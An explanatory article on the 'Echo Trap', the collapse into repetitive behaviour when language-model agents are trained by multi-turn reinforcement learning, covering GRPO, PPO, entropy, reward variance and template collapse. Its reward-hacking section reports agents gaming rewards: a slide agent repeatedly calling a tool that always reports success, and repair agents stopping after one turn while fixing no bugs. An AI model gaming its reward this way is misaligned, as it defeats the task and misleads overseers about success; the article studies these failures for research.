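# The Echo Trap: loss of diversity in multi-turn reinforcement learning of language models

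## How a language model is trained by reinforcement over several turns

In reinforcement learning, a model produces some behaviour, a program or a person scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after the initial training on text. They used it first to fit answers to human preferences, then to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, and increasingly they use it to train agents, which are models that work on a task through repeated exchanges with a game, a website or a software tool. Agent training can collapse into repetition, a failure that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) named the Echo Trap in *RAGEN*.

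Most of the vocabulary comes from older work on robots and games. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on everything the model has read and written so far. The *environment* is the program that responds to the model's output and returns a numerical score, called the *reward*.

### One answer or many turns

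In single-turn training, an episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. For example, the model reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution, and a checker returns 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) calls this a degenerate decision problem because the episode ends as soon as the model responds, so its answer cannot affect what it has to respond to next.

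In multi-turn training, the model's output can change what it reads next. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, a player moves boxes onto target cells in a small walled grid. The player pushes a box by walking into it and can never pull one back. A *turn* begins when the model reads the current grid as text (the observation). The model writes its reasoning and then a short list of moves, and the environment carries out the moves and returns a new grid and a reward. *SAPO* (2026), a training method for agents, uses a similar format in which each response contains reasoning and a command, and only the command reaches the environment. The reasoning can therefore affect the reward only through the actions that follow it.

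Wang and colleagues show a complete episode with one box. At the start, the player stands directly below the box, and the target is one cell up and one to the right of the box. The model writes that it needs to push the target, which the game does not allow, and issues the moves right, right, up. Walls block both moves to the right, and the move up pushes the box against the top wall, next to the target. The reward for this turn is −0.3, a penalty of 0.1 per move. In the second turn, the model issues left, left, up, which moves the player to the left of the box and earns another −0.3. In the third, right, right, up pushes the box onto the target and earns +1.0. The total reward for the three turns is 0.4.

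The order of moves matters in multi-turn training because a mistake in one turn can rule out success in later turns, a problem that single-turn training doesn't have. After the first turn, the moves right, up, left, left would have pushed the box into the upper left corner, where no later push could free it. The model could have kept playing for several turns with no chance of success.

The full record of an episode, with its observations, reasoning, actions and rewards, is a *trajectory*, usually written τ. Single-turn training looks for the model weights θ that maximise the expected reward of one answer. In RAGEN the aim is to maximise the expected total reward of a trajectory:

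$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy with weights θ, and R(τ) is the sum of the rewards over all turns. Environments differ in when they give rewards. Some give them during the task, such as small rewards for progress or Sokoban's penalty for each move, while many give none until the task ends. Environments also differ in how much the model can observe. Sokoban displays the whole grid at every turn, whereas in the text game used as an example in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model goes south and learns only that it is now in front of a garden.

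### One training step

Training alternates between playing and learning. It starts with a *rollout*, in which the current policy generates trajectories. Wang and colleagues draw 8 starting positions and have the policy play each 16 times, which gives 128 trajectories. Each episode has at most 5 turns and 10 moves. The 16 attempts at one position can differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

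The environment scores the attempts, and the algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*. An advantage states how much better an output did than some baseline. The update then changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up study, write the part of the update that comes from the task as

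$$g_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$$

where x is the starting prompt, G the number of trajectories that share it, and A<sub>i</sub> the advantage of trajectory i. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that trajectory more probable. The advantage fixes the sign and size of the step.

The updates change the policy slightly, and the cycle begins again with new rollouts. In RAGEN, each update uses 32 rollouts, so a round of 128 yields 4 updates and a run of 200 rounds yields 800. Rollouts quickly become less useful for training as the policy changes. When Wang and colleagues reused one set for 5 or 10 updates in a row, the agents learned more slowly and did worse on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained on fresh rollouts.

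### Advantages within a group

The baseline can come from several places. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it comes from the other attempts at the same prompt. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

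DeepSeek used the formula for single answers to mathematics problems. RAGEN uses the same formula, but R<sub>i</sub> is now the total reward of a trajectory. Suppose the policy plays the same Sokoban position four times, with a reward of 1 if it solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
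| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A solved puzzle earns the same reward in every row, but its advantage depends on the results of the other attempts in its group. A single success gets a larger advantage than each of two successes would in a group of the same size. The advantage of a single success also grows with the size of the group, reaching +3.87 among 16 attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, since dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The exact figures also depend on how the variance is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The figures in the table come from dividing by G. Software that divides by G − 1 gives ±0.87 in the first row, and +1.5 and −0.5 in the second.

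The division also removes the scale of the rewards, which matters in environments like Sokoban, where rewards take many values. If four attempts all fail, and three score −0.9 while the fourth scores −0.8 because it made one fewer move, their advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. The fourth would get the same advantage if it had solved the puzzle and the other three had failed with equal scores.

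In the last row of the table, the advantages are zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero). The sum in the update is therefore also zero, and the model learns nothing about the task from the group, whether all four trajectories failed or all four succeeded. The spread of rewards among trajectories that start from the same prompt is called the *reward variance*. Groups with no reward variance become more common as a model improves. In *DAPO* (2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on single-turn mathematics, the number of prompts that the model always answered correctly kept rising during training. The team discarded these prompts, along with those the model always failed, and drew others until the batch was full.

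GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a trajectory. If the printed Sokoban episode scored higher than the others in its group, training uses that one advantage to make both the winning push in the third turn and the sentence about pushing the target more likely. This is coarse even for a single answer. Over several turns it gives separate decisions the same credit, and how to divide the credit among them is a research problem of its own.

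### The critic and the three restraints

RAGEN also tests an older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO normally takes its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to estimate, at each point of an episode, how much reward is still to come. With RAGEN's settings, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's estimate at that point.

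Different tokens of one trajectory can then receive different advantages. If a push jams the box into a corner, a good critic's estimate is high just before the push and low afterwards. The tokens that led to the push get a clearly negative advantage, while the tokens written after it, when the game was already lost, get one close to zero. This works only if the critic is accurate, and the critic also adds memory and computation, since in PPO it is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* drops the critic partly for that reason and partly because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate estimates for the earlier ones.

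Both methods use *clipping* to limit how far an update can change the policy. The algorithm divides a token's new probability by its probability at the time of the rollout. Once that ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not improve the objective. When Schulman and colleagues removed clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, the average score fell from 0.82 to −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that it is neither a hard limit nor a safety guarantee.

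Clipping also limits increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. In an example from *DAPO* with the usual band, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 disappears above 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the bound is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The *KL penalty* grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The gap is measured by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Clipping compares the policy only with its own recent version, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty counteracts this cumulative change. Its weight varies widely between projects and is 0.04 in DeepSeekMath but 0.001 in the basic version of RAGEN. DAPO omits the penalty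 on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

The *entropy bonus* is a small extra reward for keeping outputs unpredictable. Entropy measures how spread out the model's outputs are for a given input. It is zero if the model always writes the same thing and high if many continuations are about equally likely. Schulman and colleagues describe the bonus as a way "to ensure sufficient exploration", and RAGEN uses a weight of 0.001 for it.

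Neither the KL penalty nor the entropy bonus depends on whether the model solved the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the part of the update from the task reward shrank as the variance fell, while the part from these two terms stayed the same. So when all the attempts at a prompt score alike, the two terms can still change the weights, but the change doesn't depend on how well the model did at Sokoban.

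### Four test environments

The RAGEN experiments use four environments, three of them deliberately small. In Bandit, the model chooses between two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. One option always gives a reward of 0.15. The other gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is higher (0.25) even though it usually gives nothing. Bandit has only one turn, which makes it a useful comparison for the other three environments.

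Sokoban takes several turns and involves no chance. Its stated rewards are +1 for a box on a target, −1 for a box off target, +10 for finishing the puzzle and −0.1 per move, though the episode printed in the paper shows a smaller sum at the end. In FrozenLake, the model must cross slippery ice to a goal while avoiding holes. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and slips sideways the rest. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

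The realistic environment is WebShop, a simulated shopping site introduced in *WebShop* (2022), with over 1.1 million products taken from Amazon. The model has to search, click through pages and buy an item that fits a written request, for example a beige pillow of a certain size for under 30 dollars.

### Why exploration matters

In this loop, the policy trains only on its own attempts, so a strategy it never tries can't be reinforced, however good it is. Supervised training does not have this limit, since it copies solutions from outside. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 Sokoban solutions from a search program, it solved 74.6% of the test puzzles, against 20.3% for their best reinforcement learning method. On FrozenLake the two methods were close, at 23% and 21.8%. In Sokoban, trial and error mostly failed to find good solutions that existed. Missing exploration may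 not explain the whole Sokoban gap, though, because the copied solutions also supply the right move at every turn, which is a much richer signal than a score.

Grouping attempts makes the dependence sharper. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle succeeds independently with probability 1 in 100, and the reward is 1 or 0. Only about 15% of groups of 16 then contain a success, and the rest contribute nothing. At a success rate of 1 in 5, about 97% of groups contain both successes and failures. At 99 in 100, the share falls back to about 15%, so learning is fastest when the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

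Chance can also push the policy the wrong way. In Bandit, for example, four attempts might include one safe choice and three risky ones. The probability that all three risky choices return nothing is 0.42. The rewards are then 0.15, 0, 0 and 0, the safe choice gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes the worse option more likely. Later rollouts can correct this if the policy still picks the risky option often enough to receive its reward. If the probability of that choice has fallen close to zero, the policy almost never receives the reward, and clipping slows the recovery even when it does.

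Entropy is therefore worth monitoring during training. *DAPO* reports that in initial runs with plain PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly until the responses sampled for some prompts were nearly identical. In Sokoban, identical moves from the same position earn identical rewards, so the advantages are zero and the task reward does nothing to restore variety. In FrozenLake, identical plans can score differently because the player can slip on the ice, and the update then reinforces the attempts that succeeded by chance.

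## What the Echo Trap is and how it was found

The name Echo Trap comes from the RAGEN experiments, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2025. They trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on Bandit, Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop. They used a model with 3 billion weights for WebShop and one with 0.5 billion for the other three, smaller tasks. Training ran for up to 200 rounds on the small tasks but only 100 on WebShop, where long web pages slowed training. On the three small tasks, scores rose at first and then collapsed.

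The team tracked each run using a fixed set of 256 test prompts per environment. It recorded the success rate, entropy, response length and standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same prompt. It also recorded the gradient norm, which is the size of the weight change indicated by the training data.

### From varied reasoning to a fixed phrase

In the Bandit prompt, the model has to infer from the names of two options which one probably gives the higher reward. An appendix compares responses from before training and at step 150. In one response from before training, the model connected Dragon with patience and reliability and Phoenix with speed and creativity. In another, it reasoned that the names suggested different rewards and that Phoenix would probably give more on average. At step 150, the responses were almost interchangeable. Two opened with "My initial intention is to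 pick arm Dragon" and then picked it. A third mentioned an analysis of both options but didn't include it.

Dragon, the risky option, is the better choice because its average reward is higher. The model chose the right action but no longer gave reasons for it, so the example illustrates the repetition better than the harm.

The RAGEN paper also includes episodes in which a model repeats itself over several turns. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter model shopping for a beige pillow writes the same sentence about searching for beige pillows under 30 dollars in turns 2, 3 and 9. It selects the color beige latte in turn 3 and black in turn 9. In a FrozenLake episode, a model of the same size repeats one plan regardless of the results of its moves. These episodes come from a comparison of small and large models, not of early and late training, so they don't show that reinforcement learning caused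 the repetition.

### Warning signs in the training curves

In FrozenLake with PPO, the standard deviation of rewards fell sharply at about step 40, while mean reward fell only at about step 90. FrozenLake rewards are either 1 or 0, apart from a small penalty for malformed output. Suppose a fifth of all attempts succeed. The standard deviation within each group of attempts at the same grid is about 0.4 if every grid has the same 1 in 5 chance of being solved, but zero if the model always solves a fifth of the grids and never solves the rest. So if mean reward held steady after step 40, attempts at the same grid must have begun to earn the same reward more often, as one would expect if the policy had stopped varying its plans.

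The Bandit curve is harder to read as a warning. The standard deviation reached its lowest point near step 70, but mean reward kept rising until about step 120, so stopping at the low point would have missed the run's best result. The stated rewards suggest that the low point was harmless and reflected the model's preference for the safe option. A group that always picks that option has a standard deviation of zero, while a group that always picks Dragon has one of about 0.43, because Dragon's payoff depends on chance. This explanation fits the RAGEN team's account that agents in this game learn the safe choice first and move to the risky one later.

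The gradient norm spiked at about step 170 in Bandit, 110 in Sokoban and 90 in FrozenLake. The team associates these spikes with abrupt changes in the policy's behaviour or with unstable rewards. The spikes provide less advance warning than the standard deviation does. In FrozenLake, the spike coincided with the fall in mean reward, and in Bandit it came about 50 steps after mean reward peaked.

Training on WebShop did not collapse, and its rewards stayed varied throughout. The team attributes the variety to the open-ended task. However, the WebShop model was six times as large. Its training also ended at step 100, before the step at which gradients spiked in Sokoban and Bandit, so a longer run might have collapsed too.

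Training collapsed with both PPO and GRPO, though at different times. PPO generally did better, except in FrozenLake, where it tended to collapse earlier. The team suspects that this came from PPO's critic, which has to estimate future reward. That is hard on slippery ice, where similar positions can lead to very different results.

### The second use of the name

*Escaping the Echo Trap* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Echo Trap" for a failure in self-correction. The model receives a mathematics problem and an answer, and is then prompted to review and revise the answer up to three times, with each revision counting as a turn. The model tends to copy its previous answer. Du and colleagues argue that training reinforces this because repeating a partly correct answer is a safer way to keep the reward than attempting a new one.

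Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the next, measures copying, and it shrinks from round to round. After training with GRPO, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 65.2% to 72.0% with the first revision, then fell to 70.8% and 69.8% with the next two. A small edit distance is fine when the answer is correct, but it is a problem here because more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong and further revision did not fix them. The base model also revised poorly without any reinforcement learning, and its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 41.8% over three revisions.

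In RAGEN, the repetition develops from one episode to the next as training goes on, while in the self-correction study it also develops from turn to turn within an episode. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) uses the name differently, for a policy repeating conservative outputs that bring short-term rewards. This description fits copying well but not the Bandit example, where the policy repeats the risky choice.

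Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the name Echo Trap when the episodes of agents that repair software become very long and repetitive. Their system, *EvoTrainer*, runs and diagnoses training experiments automatically, and its filter counts any episode of more than 60 turns that earns no reward for correctness.

### A definition that covers both uses

One definition covers the findings of both the RAGEN and self-correction studies. A policy is in an Echo Trap when multi-turn reinforcement learning has led it to repeat a few rewarded patterns, across episodes or across the turns of one episode, and it has largely stopped trying alternatives that would earn more reward.

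Identifying an Echo Trap therefore requires three signs. First, repetition must have grown during reinforcement learning, which has to be shown by comparing the model with an earlier version. Second, the repeated pattern must have earned reward during training. A model that repeats garbled text because an update damaged its weights has a different problem. Third, a better result must have been within the model's reach, since otherwise it isn't trapped. This is the hardest sign to establish, because it depends on what the model would have done under different training.

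Falling reward variance, falling entropy, gradient spikes and falling scores are frequent signs, but the definition doesn't require them. The case for leaving out falling scores comes from one of Chen and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-weight model, in which the share of repaired bugs rose from 29.7% at step 75 to 33.3% at step 125. Over the same period, the average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76, and by the end three in five episodes ran past 70 turns. By then their filter was flagging 194 episodes as degenerate, up from 23 at the start of training. They then abandoned the run and kept another version, whose final score was 31.5%, so nobody knows whether the rise would have lasted.

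It is also unclear whether this run meets the definition. The filter is based on length and failure, so a long, varied and unsuccessful search would trigger it just as easily as a repetitive one. The average training reward had fallen from 0.59 to 0.45, so it is doubtful that reward favored the long episodes. The run does show that a model's behaviour can change seriously while its test score rises.

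### Model collapse

The RAGEN paper compares the Echo Trap with *model collapse*, which happens when models learn from text that earlier models generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process over several generations. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the original would never have made. When the team included a random tenth of the original data in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

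This training is supervised and involves no reward. Rare outputs disappear because a limited sample can miss them, and the next model then cannot learn them. The simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse has a fixed list of possible outputs and a learner that makes no errors. In that case, the process ends with a single output, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. A phrase that the first model used 10% of the time would therefore take over in 10% of runs, however useful it was. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on model output, but it makes phrases that accompany high rewards more likely to survive.

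The comparison is also loose because researchers disagree on what model collapse means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. The Echo Trap resembles the definition in which the variety of a model's output shrinks towards zero, but has little to do with another that requires the error on real data to grow without limit.

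### Convergence on a good strategy

A policy that has found the best strategy will also repeat itself. If a Sokoban position has only one shortest solution, 16 identical attempts may be what the designers wanted. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues point out that falling entropy may only mean that the model has become more specialised and confident. Telling convergence from a trap requires finding out whether the model could still have improved.

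Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, ran something close to this test. They trained an agent that answers research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Late in training, its entropy dropped sharply, its score stopped improving and it kept to a narrow set of search habits. Their system raises an alarm only when, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by a set amount while the score has barely moved. They then went back to the model saved at step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. Reward began to rise again, and the resumed run did better on validation questions than the original run did after step 20.

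The plateau was therefore below the limit of what the model could learn. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because the team changed two settings at once and describes only one case of recovery. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The final model scored 42.3% on one benchmark when it could use tools for 75 rounds and 35.7% when it had 50, so checkpoints can be compared fairly only if they had the same number of rounds.

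### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimises a reward that is an imperfect stand-in for the real goal and does badly on the goal itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold, counting a policy as hacking when its true reward drops below that of a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. In its example, a traffic controller is rewarded for the average speed of the cars and has autonomous vehicles block the ramps onto a highway. Traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars on the ramps stand still.

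An Echo Trap can occur even when the reward matches what the designers want. In FrozenLake, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the collapsed policy earned less of it. By contrast, a policy that hacks its reward earns more of the measured reward, and may do so in many different ways.

The two can still occur together. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that makes slides. One of its tools reviewed the slides and reported success every time. Each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01, and the agent ended up calling only that tool. Meanwhile, mean reward per step rose from −0.24 at steps 300 to 349 to about −0.1 after step 500.

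A more carefully controlled case comes from Chen and colleagues. In some of their software runs, they multiplied the reward for correctness by an efficiency factor:

$$\text{efficiency} = 1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{maximum turns}}$$

In one of these runs, which gave partial credit for correctness, the average episode shrank from 36.5 turns to a single turn by step 175. The share of repaired bugs fell from 24.7% to zero, yet the average correctness reward rose from 0.83 to 0.91. The formula favored stopping early because an agent that stops after one turn keeps nearly all of its 0.91, while a complete repair that takes half the allowed turns earns 0.85. By the end, 97% of the groups had almost no reward variance. A control run with the same partial credit but no efficiency factor kept repairing between 26% and 30% of the bugs from step 50 onwards, so a better strategy was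 available.

This run has all three necessary signs of an Echo Trap, though Chen and colleagues don't call it one. It is also a clear case of reward hacking. Fixing the reward would probably have been enough here, but that isn't an option in FrozenLake, where the reward was already correct.

### Whether the trap needs many turns

The best-known example of the Echo Trap comes from Bandit, which has only one turn, so it doesn't fit a definition that requires several. It also doesn't fit because the repeated choice was the best one available.

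Similar failures are common in single-turn training. In the early DAPO runs on mathematics problems, responses to some prompts became nearly identical. *What Makes Reasoning Invalid* (2025) describes models that repeat their earlier reasoning when they should be checking their work, which it calls Echo Reflection. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training collapsed quickly for a model learning to predict what an environment will return. The team had cut each recorded trajectory into several training samples that shared a long beginning, and keeping one sample per trajectory solved the problem. The team relates this to the Echo Trap, but the model made only one prediction per sample, so the similarity of the samples seems to have mattered more than the number of turns.

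Having several turns makes it possible for the model to copy from one turn to the next. Early choices also determine which situations the model meets later, so Tai and colleagues argue that a modest loss of variety at each step can become a large loss over a whole episode. For example, a policy with two equally likely options at each of five turns can follow 32 courses if each choice leads somewhere different. If the variety at each turn shrinks to the equivalent of 1.5 options, only about 8 courses remain. In a single-turn task, the same change reduces 2 options to 1.5.

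RAGEN doesn't measure how much this matters. The gradient spike came later in Bandit than in the multi-turn tasks, which is consistent with the argument, but the tasks also differ in rewards, difficulty and randomness. It seems best to treat what happened in Bandit as a related single-turn problem and reserve the name "Echo Trap" for cases where the model's own earlier turns affect what it does next.

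### When falling reward variance is a warning

*What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses in its advice on diagnosing training runs that a model learns nothing about the task from a group with equal scores, whether those scores are high or low. The variance therefore has to be read together with the mean.

| Reward variance | Mean reward | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Near the best possible | Mastery | Every attempt solves a Sokoban position by the shortest route |
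| Falls | Flat at a low level | Warning | Every attempt at a Sokoban position fails with the same moves |
| Falls | Falls | Collapse under way | The FrozenLake run with PPO by about step 90 |
| Falls | Rises while the success rate drops | Reward hacking | Repair agents that stop after one turn |
| Stays high | Near the best possible | Mastery of a game of chance | Every attempt in Bandit picks Dragon |

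Averages over many prompts can hide the difference between the first two rows. If a model has mastered half of the positions and fails the other half in the same way each time, the variance is close to zero and the mean looks acceptable. Someone monitoring the run has to check the two halves separately, because only the failed positions are a concern.

Another difficulty is that the best possible reward is often unknown. It is easy to calculate in Bandit because the best policy always chooses Dragon. By this standard, a model that prefers Phoenix at step 70 should be flagged, even though the RAGEN model later improved. In a shopping or research task, there may be no such figure. Researchers can then only compare the run with others on the same prompts or, as Tai and colleagues did, return to an earlier checkpoint and test whether more exploration gives better results.

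## Which diversity is lost: entropy, input dependence and variety of outcomes

The Echo Trap is a loss of diversity, but researchers measure diversity in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls. A model can word its reasoning differently on every attempt at a puzzle and still make the same moves. It can also produce varied reasoning that doesn't depend on which puzzle it is solving. A team that monitors only one measure may miss an important loss in another.

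### Tokens, reasoning, actions and outcomes

Token entropy is the easiest measure to record. The training software averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over all positions in a response. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, four give 2, and a token the model is certain about gives zero. Many tokens are routine, such as the second half of a word, and the average falls as the model becomes sure of them.

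Anyone who watches only token entropy might mistake a healthy run for one that has stopped exploring. In an experiment from *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), token entropy collapsed in a model with 7 billion weights, both with GRPO and with a newer method called HICRA. Semantic entropy, which measures variety among reasoning strategies instead of tokens, stayed high. It was higher with HICRA than with GRPO, and HICRA also reached better accuracy.

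*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep token entropy high by choosing at random among plausible tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. Measuring the entropy of whole responses doesn't solve this, because invalid lines of reasoning vastly outnumber valid ones and the measure counts both alike. Other measures compare finished responses. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists training methods that reward low token overlap between them or large distances between their embeddings (numerical representations of text). But two solutions can differ in wording and still take the same approach.

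Variety of actions concerns what the model does, regardless of what it writes beforehand. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) examines models that learned board games by supervised fine-tuning. They often lost more variety in their moves than their gain in accuracy required, especially when they reasoned before moving. Training on several optimal moves per position partly prevented this loss. The result shows that writing out reasoning doesn't keep a model's choices varied, though it isn't an example of the Echo Trap because it involved no reinforcement learning.

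Variety of outcomes concerns the results of a model's attempts rather than their text. It can be measured by reward variance or by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never the rest. Both succeed on 50% of single attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.6% of the problems and the second still solves 50%.

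*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats a fall in pass@k as a sign that a model has settled on a few solutions and neglects other valid ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a model in training with its base model, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The trained model eventually solved fewer of them. It also gave a narrower range of answers to questions it had never solved. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to concentrate on one answer for the questions it solves, and this carries over to the unsolved ones.

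Such a comparison can help to show that the model could have done better, as the definition of an Echo Trap requires. If an earlier checkpoint solves a problem within 64 attempts and the current one doesn't, the model was once able to find the solution. Pass@k is less useful for tasks that can be solved by guessing. In Bandit, a model that picks at random will choose the better option at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

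### Varied for one prompt, the same for all

In *RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues separate variety for one input from variety across inputs. They write X for everything the model has read before it reasons in a given turn, including its own earlier turns. Z is the reasoning it then writes, called a *trace*. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

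H(Z|X) is the entropy of the reasoning Z for a given input X, averaged over inputs. It is high if the model's reasoning varies across repeated runs on the same input. I(X;Z) is the *mutual information* between input and reasoning, or *input dependence*. It measures how much the reasoning can tell us about the input.

Each part can be high or low, which gives four regimes. The table illustrates them with two equally likely prompts, A and B. Each prompt has either one possible trace or two equally likely ones.

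| Regime | Traces for A | Traces for B | Entropy per input, H(Z\|X) | Input dependence, I(X;Z) | Total, H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> | b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub> | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Compressed reasoning | a<sub>1</sub> | b<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
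| Low-entropy collapse | c<sub>1</sub> | c<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With diverse reasoning, each of the two prompts has its own two traces, so you can tell from any trace which prompt produced it, which is 1 bit of information. In *template collapse*, both prompts share the same two traces. Entropy per input is still 1 bit, but a trace no longer contains any information about the prompt. Total entropy doesn't distinguish template collapse from compressed reasoning either, because it is 1 bit in both. In compressed reasoning, the model has one fixed response to each prompt, but the response still depends on the prompt.

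The equation also shows how an entropy bonus could do harm. Input dependence falls whenever entropy per input rises by more than total entropy. Suppose the bonus leads the model with diverse reasoning to use all four of its traces equally often for both prompts. Entropy per input then rises from 1 bit to 2, total entropy stays at 2 bits, and input dependence falls from 1 bit to zero. Wang and colleagues consider such a fall plausible in practice because the bonus rewards varied reasoning on each prompt but not reasoning that differs between prompts.

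Template collapse and the Echo Trap overlap but differ. Template collapse concerns only the reasoning text, so a model could show it by writing boilerplate and still avoid the Echo Trap by making good moves in Sokoban. The Bandit responses at step 150 look more like low-entropy collapse than template collapse, although the original RAGEN experiments didn't measure input dependence.

The evidence for template collapse comes mainly from models with 3 billion weights, trained for up to 400 rounds. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, input dependence fell well before the success rate did. Some models with low input dependence still formatted nearly all of their responses correctly, so checking the format would not have revealed the problem. Reasoning also became shorter in eight environments, though this is weaker evidence because a model that has learned a task may need fewer words.

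Wang and colleagues say that entropy does not reveal template collapse, but in the same curves entropy rose sharply as input dependence fell. A monitor set to flag only falling entropy would have missed the problem. Flagging sudden rises as well would have triggered an alarm, but would not have identified what was wrong.

### How to measure input dependence

Exact mutual information is out of reach, since it would require the probability of every possible text. *RAGEN-2* estimates it with a matching test instead:

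1. Take the P prompts in a training batch and the G traces that the model wrote for each.
2. For every trace, compute how probable the model finds that exact text after each of the P prompts. The model writes nothing new in this step.
3. Check whether the prompt that really produced the trace gives it the highest probability.
4. Compare the share of correct matches with the share expected by chance, 1/P.

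Chance is 1.56% with 64 prompts, but 12.5% with the 8 prompts in the standard *RAGEN-2* batch. A result of 15% would therefore indicate almost complete template collapse in a batch of 8, but would be nearly ten times chance in a batch of 64.

The test counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. A second version measures the margin by comparing a trace's probability under its own prompt with its average probability under all prompts in the batch:

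$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left[\log p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)\right]$$

Z<sub>i,k</sub> is the k-th trace for prompt i, and dividing by its length |Z<sub>i,k</sub>| gives a per-token value. In the two-prompt example, we treat each trace as a single token. With diverse reasoning, a<sub>1</sub> has probability 1/2 under its own prompt and 0 under the other, so its average probability over the two prompts is 1/4. The logarithms of 1/2 and 1/4 differ by 1 bit. With shared traces, c<sub>1</sub> has probability 1/2 under both prompts, so the average is also 1/2 and the difference is zero. The estimate matches the exact value in both cases.

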